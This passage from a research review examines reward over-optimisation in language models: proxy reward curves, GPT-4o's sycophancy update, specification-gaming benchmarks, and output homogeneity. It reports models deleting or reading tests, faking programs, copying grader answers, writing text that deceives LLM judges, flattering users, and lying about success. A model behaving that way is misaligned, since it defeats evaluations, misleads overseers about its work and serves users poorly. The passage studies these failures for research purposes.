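Roughly, α reflects how much true value the search gains at first, and β reflects how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. Gao and colleagues estimated both from the data.

Suppose the first curve has invented values of 1 for α and 0.1 for β, so that true value is *d*(1 − 0.1*d*). True value is 1.6 when *d* is 2, peaks at 2.5 when *d* is 5, and falls back to 1.6 when *d* is 8. The gain is gone when *d* reaches 10, and beyond that the answers are worse than they were before optimisation. If the proxy score equals *d*, it keeps rising throughout. The gap between the two scores is then 0.1*d*², which starts small and widens at an increasing rate.

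This curve peaks at α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, so halving β doubles both the distance to the peak and its height. A worse proxy, with a β of 0.3, would peak at a *d* of 1.67, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 43 answers. Choosing the best of 1,000 instead would give about a fifth less true value and take much more work. With β at 0.1, the peak would correspond to the best of roughly 200 billion answers, so nobody sampling in this way would reach it.

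The curve for reinforcement learning falls more slowly after its peak. It returns to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance, whatever the values of α and β. The position of its peak is also more sensitive to the quality of the proxy. If α is 1 and β falls from 0.4 to 0.2, the peak moves from *d* = 4.5 to about *d* = 55.

Gao and colleagues found that larger proxies did better in both cases, with the coefficients changing smoothly as the proxy grew. More training data generally helped too, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned hardly anything. A larger language model gained less from optimisation because its answers started out better, but it did not exploit the proxy noticeably more. These results support the optimists about the degree of the problem, but they don't show that the peak ever disappears. The formulas could not show this, because both have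 a peak whenever β is above zero.

The gold scorer is itself a reward model trained on human judgements, so it makes errors too. It resembles the proxies in design and early training, and may share some of their mistakes. If a language model found an answer that both scored too highly, Gao and colleagues' graphs would show an improvement. A fixed scorer also doesn't reflect how people's judgements change when they are tired or have lived with the results for a month. The rise and fall is unlikely to be an artefact of the method, because Stiennon and colleagues saw it with human judges, but the peak may come at a different point when people do the judging.

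### Better judges

If a fixed reward model fails because optimisation leads the language model to produce unfamiliar outputs, one remedy is to collect new judgements of those outputs and retrain the reward model. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, using a synthetic gold standard as Gao and colleagues had. Over successive rounds, the reward models came closer to the gold scores and over-optimisation tended to decrease, though the improvements got smaller each time. Language models that had gone badly wrong in an early round often failed to recover unless training restarted from the original model. This supports Grace's view that correction can work, though it works best before the damage has accumulated.

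Another approach is to use a language model as the judge, often letting it reason in writing before it gives a score. Such a judge can check an argument instead of reacting to its style, but it can still be fooled. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested language models that compared answers with a known correct solution. Many of them sometimes accepted an "answer" that consisted only of a colon, or of an opening phrase such as "Thought process:". The researchers had noticed the problem when a training run collapsed. The model had learned to write little more than such an opening, and the judge was rewarding it. Adding examples of empty answers to a judge's training data almost stopped this particular trick from working.

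*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison, using tasks where no program can check the answer. The researchers used a large language model as the gold judge and trained smaller judges on its preferences. Some of these smaller judges reasoned before scoring. Training against the non-reasoning judges readily led to reward hacking, while training against the reasoning judges produced models that continued to score well with the gold judge.

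When the researchers read the high-scoring answers, they found that the models had learned to write text that deceives language-model judges, including the gold judge. The same text scored well on a popular public benchmark that also uses a language model as its judge. On a graph like Gao and colleagues', the peak would seem to have disappeared, because better judges had removed the visible decline without making the answers correspondingly better. A synthetic gold standard can share the weaknesses of the judge used in training, so a missing peak is good news only if the final check doesn't share them.

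These studies suggest that larger reward models and fresh judgements delay over-optimisation, and that reasoning makes a judge harder to exploit in some ways but not in others. None establishes that a learned judge is safe to optimise without limit. KL penalties limit the optimisation, but they can fail when a reward model occasionally makes enormous errors.

### Approval in a released product

The same kind of problem reached the public in April 2025. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 25 April. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company thinks this happened.

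OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes the changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

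In the terms of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, honesty was still in the objective but now counted for less relative to approval. OpenAI's first statement on the episode, quoted in Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), blamed "short-term feedback". A thumbs-up records only whether an answer pleases someone today, and that answer may serve them badly over a month.

OpenAI's checks before release gave mostly good results. Its automated tests didn't measure sycophancy, even though its published guidelines for model behaviour explicitly discouraged it. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. But the trial relied on user approval, much as the new training signal did, so it was poorly suited to revealing that approval had become misleading. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers and released the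 model.

The episode is weaker evidence about over-optimisation than the laboratory studies are. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it did not publish a curve showing approval rising while a better measure of quality fell. It also changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and recent data, so the thumbs-up signal may not have been the only cause. The episode does add evidence at scale, from real users, whose judgements still rewarded behaviour that went against the company's own guidelines for its models.

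By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It then committed to testing for sycophancy before each release and to letting qualitative concerns block a launch even when the user trials look good.

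## How often do current AI systems game their specifications?

OpenAI's GPT-4o update relied on users' approval as a stand-in for their interests. When language models do long tasks on a computer, mostly programming, the stand-in is usually an automated test, which a model can pass without writing working code. In experiments for *SysAdmin* (2026), a study of power-seeking in AI agents, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 struggled for 15 turns to configure a server and then deleted the test script. GPT-5-mini could not build a database program, so it read the tests and wrote a fake program that gave the answers needed to pass them.

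Published rates of specification gaming range from zero to more than 90 per cent. Much of this variation comes from differences in how researchers create opportunities to cheat and what they count as cheating.

### Rates in different settings

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks that they could complete honestly or by taking shortcuts. One task was to find certain entries in a 50-megabyte log. The folder also contained the grader's file of precomputed answers, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 copied them in two steps. Exploit rates ranged from zero for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

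Rates of gaming can be much higher when honest work cannot succeed. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the tests for existing programming problems so that they contradicted the written instructions. Models were told to follow the instructions, and every pass was counted as cheating. GPT-5 cheated on 76 per cent of one set of tasks from real software projects, but on only 2.9 per cent of a similar set of short, self-contained problems.

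*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested models in eight settings, five of which involved no code. In one, a customer-service model had to give every customer a link for rating its performance, and the researchers checked whether it left out the link more often for rude customers than for friendly ones. In another, a sales model could meet its quota only by recording an invalid sale, such as one that belonged to a colleague. Every model gamed its task at least some of the time in most of the settings. xAI's Grok 4 had the highest rates, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 had the lowest.

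Claude models do not always have the lowest rates, however. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and found gaming rates from 20.8 per cent for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Rogero also cites a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 per cent of its attempts at an early version of a task set called MirrorCode. These results rule out any simple ranking of developers. Opus 4.6 is newer than the Claude models with low rates and was tested on different tasks, so the results cannot show whether the difference comes from the models or from their opportunities to cheat.

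Even within one study, the rate depends on the definition of reward hacking. In one *BAITBENCH* task the data contained nothing to learn, and agents often read the test answers to choose between candidate models. The judges counted this as reward hacking only if the final submission used the leaked answers, and the task's rate was only 16.3 per cent. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) avoids some of these judgement calls because software can automatically detect when an agent uses the exploits planted in 89 programming tasks.

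Evidence from ordinary use is scarcer. Rogero reports that the research group Transluce searched transcripts of real coding sessions for cases where agents lied about their success or weakened the checks on their work. Both behaviours were common, and nearly 2 per cent of the transcripts contained a flagrant or highly consequential case.

### The effect of reasoning training

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers train them by reinforcement learning, largely on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program can check. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of openly available models, each with one model from before this training and one from after. The gaming rate rose in every pair, by 32 to 170 per cent of its earlier value. The average rise was 43 per cent on non-coding tasks and 301 per cent on coding tasks. The latter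 would take a rate of 10 per cent to about 40 per cent.

Thaman found a larger difference between two DeepSeek models. DeepSeek-V3, which learned mainly from examples after its initial training, used exploits 0.6 per cent of the time, compared with 13.9 per cent for R1-Zero, which was trained from the same base model by reinforcement learning. Thaman acknowledges that the models differ in all of their training after the initial stage, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gap.

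Letting a model reason for longer had a weaker effect. All six models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested gamed more at high reasoning effort than at low, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. Two Claude models gamed at least as much without reasoning as at any reasoning level.

Gui (*Coding or Cheating?*, 2026) argues that models learn to cheat in training environments that leak the answers. He gave models unfamiliar programming problems in an environment where no answer could leak. Nearly all of them still searched for one, first in the project's history and then across the file system, mostly on the hardest problems. A habit rewarded in training would produce this behaviour, but a model without that habit might also look in those places once it was stuck, so the searches alone do not show where the behaviour came from.

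Reinforcement learning does not always teach a model to cheat, even when cheating is rewarded. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes an attempt to induce cheating with about 750 programming problems and 26 kinds of exploitable checker. Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to exploit the checkers very slowly, if at all, unless the researchers told them to look for exploits.

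The researchers then trained other models directly on examples of exploits and tested them on new kinds of exploit. When asked to cheat, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35 per cent of the new exploits. Although the two models were about equally able to cheat, GPT-OSS did so without being asked in about 25 per cent of cases, and Qwen in fewer than 5 per cent.

Training can reinforce only what a model already does at least occasionally, which may explain why the Qwen models learned so slowly. The outcome is different when an easy strategy earns reward from the start. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted the AI Safety Gridworlds to text and trained models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the visible reward. Training widened the gap between that reward and the hidden measure of performance, because the models settled on strategies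 that earned reward immediately before they had discovered safer ones. Neither larger models nor prompts that encouraged exploration solved the problem.

### Telling a model not to cheat

Asking a model not to cheat may have very little effect. In METR's 2025 experiment, whose results Rogero reproduces, a model hacked its task in 80 per cent of runs, both with the original prompt and when the prompt added "Please do not cheat." The hacking rate was 70 per cent when the prompt asked it not to "reward hack", 70 per cent when the prompt said the work would help researchers fight Alzheimer's disease, and 95 per cent when the prompt asked it to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended. These differences may be noise. If each prompt was run 20 times, for example, the difference between 80 and 70 per cent would be two runs.

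Zhong and colleagues found much larger effects. All four of their prompts forbade changing the tests. With the two loosest prompts, GPT-5 and o3 both cheated on more than 85 per cent of one set of short problems. The strictest prompt told the model to stop and explain if a test was wrong, and not to write code just to pass it. With that prompt, GPT-5 cheated on 1 per cent of the problems and o3 on 33 per cent. On tasks from real software projects, a strict prompt reduced GPT-5's cheating only from 66 per cent to 54 per cent.

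Unlike METR's short requests, the strict prompt gave the model something else to do when it could not succeed. Zhong and colleagues tested the effect of such an alternative more directly by letting models end a task and flag it for a human. On the software-project tasks, GPT-5's gaming rate fell from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also found that offering an alternative considerably reduced gaming by OpenAI's and xAI's models, but not by the others.

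An instruction forbidding the exact exploit being measured brought invalid sales close to zero but made less difference to the coding tasks. Outside an experiment, a developer rarely knows every exploit in advance and so could not write such a precise instruction. In *BAITBENCH*, half the runs included a more general warning against strategies that would not work on new data, but this did not reliably reduce cheating.

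### Do more capable models game more?

Rogero describes the evidence on whether more capable models cheat more as mixed. Zhong and colleagues found that they generally did, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. Cursor, which makes programming software, reported a similar trend except in OpenAI's GPT models.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite. It asked agents to write 30 programs, ranging from a 1,500-line parser for a data format to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately, but not tests that combined the same features. *SpecBench* measures reward hacking as the difference between the two pass rates. All the models passed nearly all the visible tests, but the weaker ones did much worse on the hidden tests.

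This measure does not distinguish cheating from poor programming, because either can produce a gap between visible and hidden test results. On a database task, one agent wrote separate code for each type of query. It passed every visible test but only 35 per cent of the hidden ones, because the parts did not work together. Zhao and colleagues say that this agent was not deliberately gaming the tests, and they found deliberate exploits rare. Similarly, many of the apparent hacks in EleutherAI's training runs were genuine but faulty attempts at the task that a lax checker had accepted.

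The studies also differ in how much a stronger model gains by working honestly. An honest model can never pass *ImpossibleBench*, so greater skill can raise the pass rate only by making cheating more successful. In *SpecBench*, a good enough program passes everything, so a stronger model needs shortcuts less. Conflicting trends are therefore to be expected even if the models' inclination to cheat does not change.

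Thaman tested the effect of difficulty by making the honest work longer or more complicated while leaving the same exploits available. The rate rose for all 13 models, including these:

| Model | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
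| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The increases for the two Claude models are too small to mean much individually, but the consistent direction across 13 models is unlikely to be chance. A new model may therefore look better behaved on an old benchmark simply because the tasks are easy for it.

Models of similar skill can game their specifications at very different rates. On the standard tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 88.5 per cent of the time and o3 87.9 per cent, yet Opus used no exploits and o3 used them in 11.8 per cent of cases. All these results most plausibly mean that capability affects which exploits a model can find and how soon it gets stuck, while its training strongly affects whether it then cheats.

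### When cheating spoils the measurement

Gaming also makes capability harder to measure. METR estimates a model's *50 per cent time horizon*, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. When METR (2026) tried to estimate this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

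METR's estimate was 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure, as it usually does, and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data. METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust.

The choice of how to score cheating affects comparisons between models. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure underestimates the model's ability if it could have done the task honestly. But if every such attempt counts as a success, the score assumes that the model could have done all of those tasks honestly.

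Gaming did not always stay inside the tests, and Rogero describes cases from 2026 in which it reached outside systems.

### Bad tests and missing values

Most of the gaming in these studies exploits a test meant to check whether code works. The people who set the task know what working code is, and they can often build a test that is harder to game. When Thaman protected the grader's files, checked intermediate steps more strictly and restricted what the models could read, exploits fell from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent and the success rate hardly changed. Zhong and colleagues cut cheating to almost nothing by hiding the tests, but this also made models worse at the original, solvable tasks.

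Adding tests is less dependable. When Zhao and colleagues let agents see tests that combined several features, the gap on the database task shrank from 35 percentage points to 9. But the gap grew by 25 points on a task that asked for a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run.

An earlier run of the compiler task came closest to a degenerate optimum. OpenAI's coding agent Codex wrote several versions, and a search procedure kept whichever scored highest on the visible tests. One version was a real compiler that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones. The search instead kept a version that passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, because it only looked up stored answers to the visible tests. The written specification required a real compiler, so the fault lay in the tests rather than in anyone's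 idea of what a compiler is for.

Few of these cases involve an objective that omits a human value, and even fewer show what fully maximising such an objective would look like. The customer-service task comes closer, because a model can have a high average rating while hiding the link from unhappy customers, but the model's instructions told it to give everyone the link. High rates of cheating show that current models often find gaps between a test and its purpose. These rates are only indirect evidence about Yudkowsky's endlessly repeating agent, which has no faulty test to exploit.

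Repetition did appear in Çağatan and Zhao's text version of the boat race, but it did not maximise the visible reward. The researchers did not tell the models the goal or how they would earn reward. GPT-5-mini ended up stepping on and off a single reward tile, much like the boat circling in its lagoon. Unlike the boat, it also scored badly on the visible reward, averaging 9.4, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which completed laps, averaged 24.1.

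## Do language models become repetitive when trained on human preferences?

A language model can become repetitive without cheating at any task. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175 per cent and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. A single mention in an answer was harmless, but over several generations of models the repetition became hard to miss. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a small part of the models' training.

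### How the goblins spread

ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which instructed the model to use playful language. Nerdy accounted for only 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins, so these mentions were about 78 times as common per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI had trained the model for this personality with a reward signal meant to encourage its style. An audit found that in 76.2 per cent of datasets, this signal scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same problems without those words.

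Creature metaphors are one way of being playful, so the signal was a proxy that partly matched what OpenAI wanted. That explains the goblins in Nerdy answers, but a third of them appeared elsewhere, and OpenAI had applied the reward only under the Nerdy instructions. During training, creature words became more common by nearly the same proportion with and without those instructions. OpenAI describes a loop:

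1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers happen to contain a verbal tic.
3. The model uses the tic more often in the answers it writes during training.
4. Developers reuse some of those answers in *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains a model to imitate example answers.
5. The model becomes still more likely to use the tic.

The same network writes the answers for every personality, so making a word likelier in one setting can make it likelier in others. Reusing the answers as examples can then carry the tic into later models. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it used the creature words more than GPT-5.4 did. Its fine-tuning data contained many goblins and gremlins, along with suspicious numbers of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs turned out to be legitimate.)

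OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so OpenAI instructed the model in Codex to avoid mentioning goblins. This account comes entirely from OpenAI, which does not report retraining a model without the Nerdy reward to show how much each step of the loop contributed.

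### Measuring sameness

Finding repetition like the goblins, which did not show up as a falling test score, requires comparing many answers with one another. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave more than 70 language models 100 open-ended requests drawn from real conversations, and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They turned each answer into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and measured how similar the embeddings were. Identical texts score 1, while answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. When a model answered the same request 50 times, the average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases.

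Asking a different model added little variety. Average similarity between the answers of two models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." Models from many developers compared time to a river when asked for a metaphor about it.

Jiang and colleagues found that 61 per cent of pairs of answers to the same request had an embedding similarity above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that such figures exaggerate the repetition, because any two sensible answers to one request share a topic and usually a format, which already makes their embeddings similar. Schaeffer and colleagues examined pairs of answers to the same request that expressed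 different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Those pairs had a median similarity of about 0.7, and 20 to 32 per cent exceeded 0.8. The models do repeat ideas, but much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same question.

When Schaeffer and colleagues labelled the metaphors in the original data directly, 90 per cent of the answers compared time to a river. When they tried twelve topics on newer models, time produced some of the least varied answers, so this example makes repetition look worse than it usually is. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so the models may have copied a human habit. Neither study measured how often people would choose the same image.

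Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NoveltyBench*, do include a small human comparison. They count two answers as different only if someone who had seen one would benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot and different names count as one. A classifier trained on 1,000 hand-labelled pairs applied this rule to ten answers from each of 20 models on 1,100 prompts. (The paper gives the classifier's accuracy as 79 per cent in one place and 71 per cent in another.)

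| Model | Distinct answers out of 10 | Combined score for variety and quality, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion parameters | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 6.74 | 2.81 |

Larger models often gave fewer distinct answers than smaller ones from the same family. Variety alone is a poor target, since the smallest Llama model gave the highest number of distinct answers but had a lower combined score than the largest Llama model.

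When asked for the best car to get in 2023, GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five of the answers that the paper prints, while eight of the researchers named eight different cars. Colleagues at one institution probably vary less than people in general, which strengthens the comparison. However, one person asked eight times would most likely name the same car each time. Whether the model should behave like one adviser or a crowd depends on the request, but a popular model that always recommends the same car gives many people the same advice.

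These models date from 2024 and early 2025. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were still repetitive, with an average similarity of 0.805 between one model's answers to the same request.

### Before and after training

None of these measurements shows that preference training caused the sameness, because none compares a model before and after that training. Robert Kirk and colleagues published such a comparison in 2024. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026), they found that reinforcement learning from human feedback made summaries less varied, both for a single text and across different texts, but made no meaningful difference to variety on an instruction-following task.

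*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) examines each stage of training separately, using Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released a copy from every stage. After learning to predict text, most versions went through supervised fine-tuning, then preference training by DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The "Think" version learned to reason from examples written by only two other models, while the "Instruct" version learned from a broader mixture. The "RL-Zero" versions went straight from text prediction to reinforcement learning. Karouzos and colleagues collected 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

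| Version | Variety left after supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | (skipped) | (skipped) | 93% |

Nearly all the loss in the Think version came before preference training, while DPO accounted for about a third of the loss in the Instruct version. Some of the preferences used for the Instruct version came from a GPT model rather than people, so the result is more about preference training in general than about human preferences.

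Some of the lost variety was not worth keeping, because it consisted of wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, less than a tenth of the loss remained on one coding test, but around 60 per cent remained on school mathematics and 83 per cent on a test of following precise instructions. On those last two tests, the model was also giving a narrower range of good answers.

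A model that gives the same answer by default may still be able to give others. In *NoveltyBench*, three leading models roughly matched the variety of the human writers when the user asked for a different answer and the models could see their earlier ones. Strong enough training can damage this ability too. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models to favour one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism over collectivism, and the models soon chose that side on nearly all new questions.

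With further training, the models also became worse at answering from the opposite side when prompted to. They mostly failed to recognise which answer belonged to that side, and only a small share of the failures were refusals. Extra training on recognition alone restored much of the lost ability and left the default mostly unchanged. Dierking and colleagues deliberately made the training one-sided, so their experiment shows what heavy pressure can do but not what has happened to any released model.

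### Objective, taste and data

Maximising expected reward favours the highest-scoring answer, even if its lead is small, and a weak KL penalty does not prevent this. Reward models may also give different scores to answers that people consider equally good. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and compared the averages with the scores of six leading reward models. The scores matched people's ratings less well among answers that people rated about equally. Part of that drop comes from looking only at similarly rated answers, since two sets of scores correlate less when the quality they measure hardly varies. Still, if a reward model gives two equally good answers different scores, training will favour one of them for no good reason.

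This explains why a model settles on a few answers, but not why models from different companies settle on the same ones. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) point to the annotators who supply the preferences. These annotators systematically favour familiar text, which the paper calls *typicality bias* and connects with findings in cognitive psychology. Among equally correct answers, they tend to prefer the one to which a language model already assigned a higher probability. A reward model that predicted their choices perfectly would therefore learn the bias too.

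A very slight bias would be enough. Suppose two answers are equally good, but the reference model gives one of them three times as often as the other. Suppose also that familiarity adds 0.1 × ln *p*_ref(*y*) to an answer's reward. The more familiar answer then earns about 0.11 more, and annotators would prefer it only 53 per cent of the time. Putting this reward into the formula for the KL-penalised optimum gives

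*p*(*y*₁)/*p*(*y*₂) = 3^(1 + 0.1/β).

Because the two answers are otherwise tied, their ratio would stay at three to one for any β without the familiarity bias. With the bias, the familiar answer, which was already the more common one, becomes nine times as common as the other when β is 0.1 and about 177,000 times as common when β is 0.01.

Typicality bias would also help explain why different models sound alike, since annotators everywhere are familiar with much the same phrases. Jiang and colleagues suggest two other explanations, that developers share data sources or that models learn from one another's output, but they did not test which is right.

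Olmo's Think version lost its variety while imitating two other models, so annotators' taste cannot explain the loss. The likely cause is narrow data, since retraining that model on the broader Instruct mixture restored about 40 per cent of the lost variety. Yet the Think and Instruct versions ended up with nearly the same variety, so Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data determine when and how sharply variety falls but not its final level. That conclusion is less secure because the Instruct version started from a copy of the fine-tuned Think model and may have inherited some of its narrowness.

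RL-Zero kept most of its variety, but it solved only 50 to 61 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 93 per cent for Think. Its stories were no better than the original model's.

### Models more varied than people

Language models are not inherently repetitive. Skobelev and colleagues compared four small models, with 2 to 4 billion parameters, with real people by measuring how often two independent answers to the same question match. The *collision ratio* is the model's match rate divided by the people's. If people split evenly between two answers to a survey question, two of their answers chosen at random match half the time. If a model always gives the same answer, its answers match every time, so its ratio is 2. A ratio of 1 means that the model is as varied as the people, and a lower ratio means that it is more varied.

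On three large opinion surveys, three of the four models had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, where 1 is the human level. The researchers then fine-tuned all four on people's answers. After about 3,000 examples, every model's typical ratio was within 10 per cent of 1 on every survey. Smaller amounts of data could initially move the ratio further from 1. One model's ratio started close to 1 but rose to 2.2 on an American survey before it recovered.

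On programming problems, two of the models wrote programs that varied more in structure than human programmers' did, with ratios as low as 0.74. Some of that extra variety may have come from mistakes in the models' code, since the human programs had all passed the website's checks but the models' programs only had to be valid Python. Fine-tuning on human solutions moved the ratios closer to 1, whether they started above or below it.

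Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap between a model's matching rate and people's cannot exceed the square root of the KL divergence between them. A model that imitates a population closely enough must therefore reproduce its variety. But preference training has a different goal from imitation, so more preference data would only teach a model more precisely which answer people like best. The matching rate is also a limited check. If 80 per cent of people say yes and 20 per cent say no, a model with those proportions reversed has the same matching rate, and so a perfect ratio of 1.

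### Good answers in a poor collection

In Karouzos and colleagues' creative-writing task, a language-model judge preferred the stories of the fully trained Olmo models to the original model's in more than 97 per cent of comparisons, but the variety of the stories fell by 63 per cent. The Think model's stories used a much wider range of wording than the original model's, so someone checking for repeated phrases would have concluded that variety had improved. A person who asks for one story is better off with the trained model, but it is worse for someone who wants ten different stories, or for readers who keep meeting the same one.

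This repetition has the same structure as a degenerate optimum, because the objective scores each answer separately and doesn't measure variety across answers, but the outcome is much milder. Most of ChatGPT's answers contained no goblins, and the trained Olmo models kept more than a third of their original variety. The models could also still produce the alternatives. Schaeffer and colleagues asked for metaphors written as a poet known for startling imagery, or told the model to avoid whatever most models would write. Among answers with a recognisable idea, the share using the most common one fell from 48 per cent to about 34. The number of different ideas did not clearly rise, so the prompts did more to reduce the use of common ideas than to add new ones.

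OpenAI's earlier wedding-party model came closer to the extreme. Developers of released models limit how hard they optimise against a reward model, and they fix habits that users complain about. The measurements therefore cover only an early stage of the process that leads to a degenerate optimum, and they cannot show how much variety would survive without these restraints. Whether the remaining repetition counts as a failure also depends on the use, since few people want varied answers from a calculator or a medical reference.

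### Effects on people's writing

In their 2024 paper *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found the same trade-off when people write with help from AI. Readers rated the assisted stories more highly, but those stories resembled one another more than stories that people wrote alone. If this holds outside the experiment, each writer has a reason to use AI and little reason to stop, because the loss of variety is spread across everyone's reading.

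Other experiments summarised by Skobelev and colleagues also found a loss of variety. People who brainstormed with ChatGPT produced more ideas, in more detail, than people who used another creativity tool, but different users' ideas were more alike. Vishakh Padmakumar and He He found that essays became less varied when people wrote them with InstructGPT, an early preference-trained model. Essays written with GPT-3, which had not had that training, showed no significant loss of variety. This comparison is the most direct evidence that preference training can affect what people write, though both models are now several years old.

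All of these experiments compare texts written for a study, so they do not show whether people who use such tools for years begin to write or think more alike when they work without them. That is the larger worry behind the phrase "artificial hivemind". Testing it requires writing that is certainly human, which is becoming harder to get. Schaeffer and colleagues paid people online to write answers for a small human baseline, but left the results out because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

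## Can novelty be written as an objective?

Language models repeat themselves partly because each answer is scored during training without regard to earlier ones. An obvious remedy is to reward newness directly. A *novelty signal* is a score for how new something is, either to a learner or compared with a record of the past. Researchers have been writing such scores since about 1990, mostly to make agents explore when other rewards are rare, not to describe a worthwhile future. The main formulas all give high scores to some outcomes that almost nobody would want, so they don't reliably describe what people find interesting.

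### Counting visits

The simplest novelty signal pays an agent for reaching situations it has seldom been in. A common version is

*r*(*s*) = 1/√*N*(*s*),

where *N*(*s*) is the number of times the agent has been in state *s*. The first visit earns 1, the fourth 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1. A thousand visits to one state earn about 62 in total, while one visit to each of a thousand states earns 1,000. An agent with this objective would not replay a single moment for ever if it could reach new states.

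But very small differences count as new states, as in Yudkowsky's video game with recoloured pixels. Suppose the state is the image from the agent's camera, and the agent finds a lamp with a dimmer. Each slight turn of the dimmer produces an image the agent has never seen, so it can collect full reward until it runs out of brightness levels.

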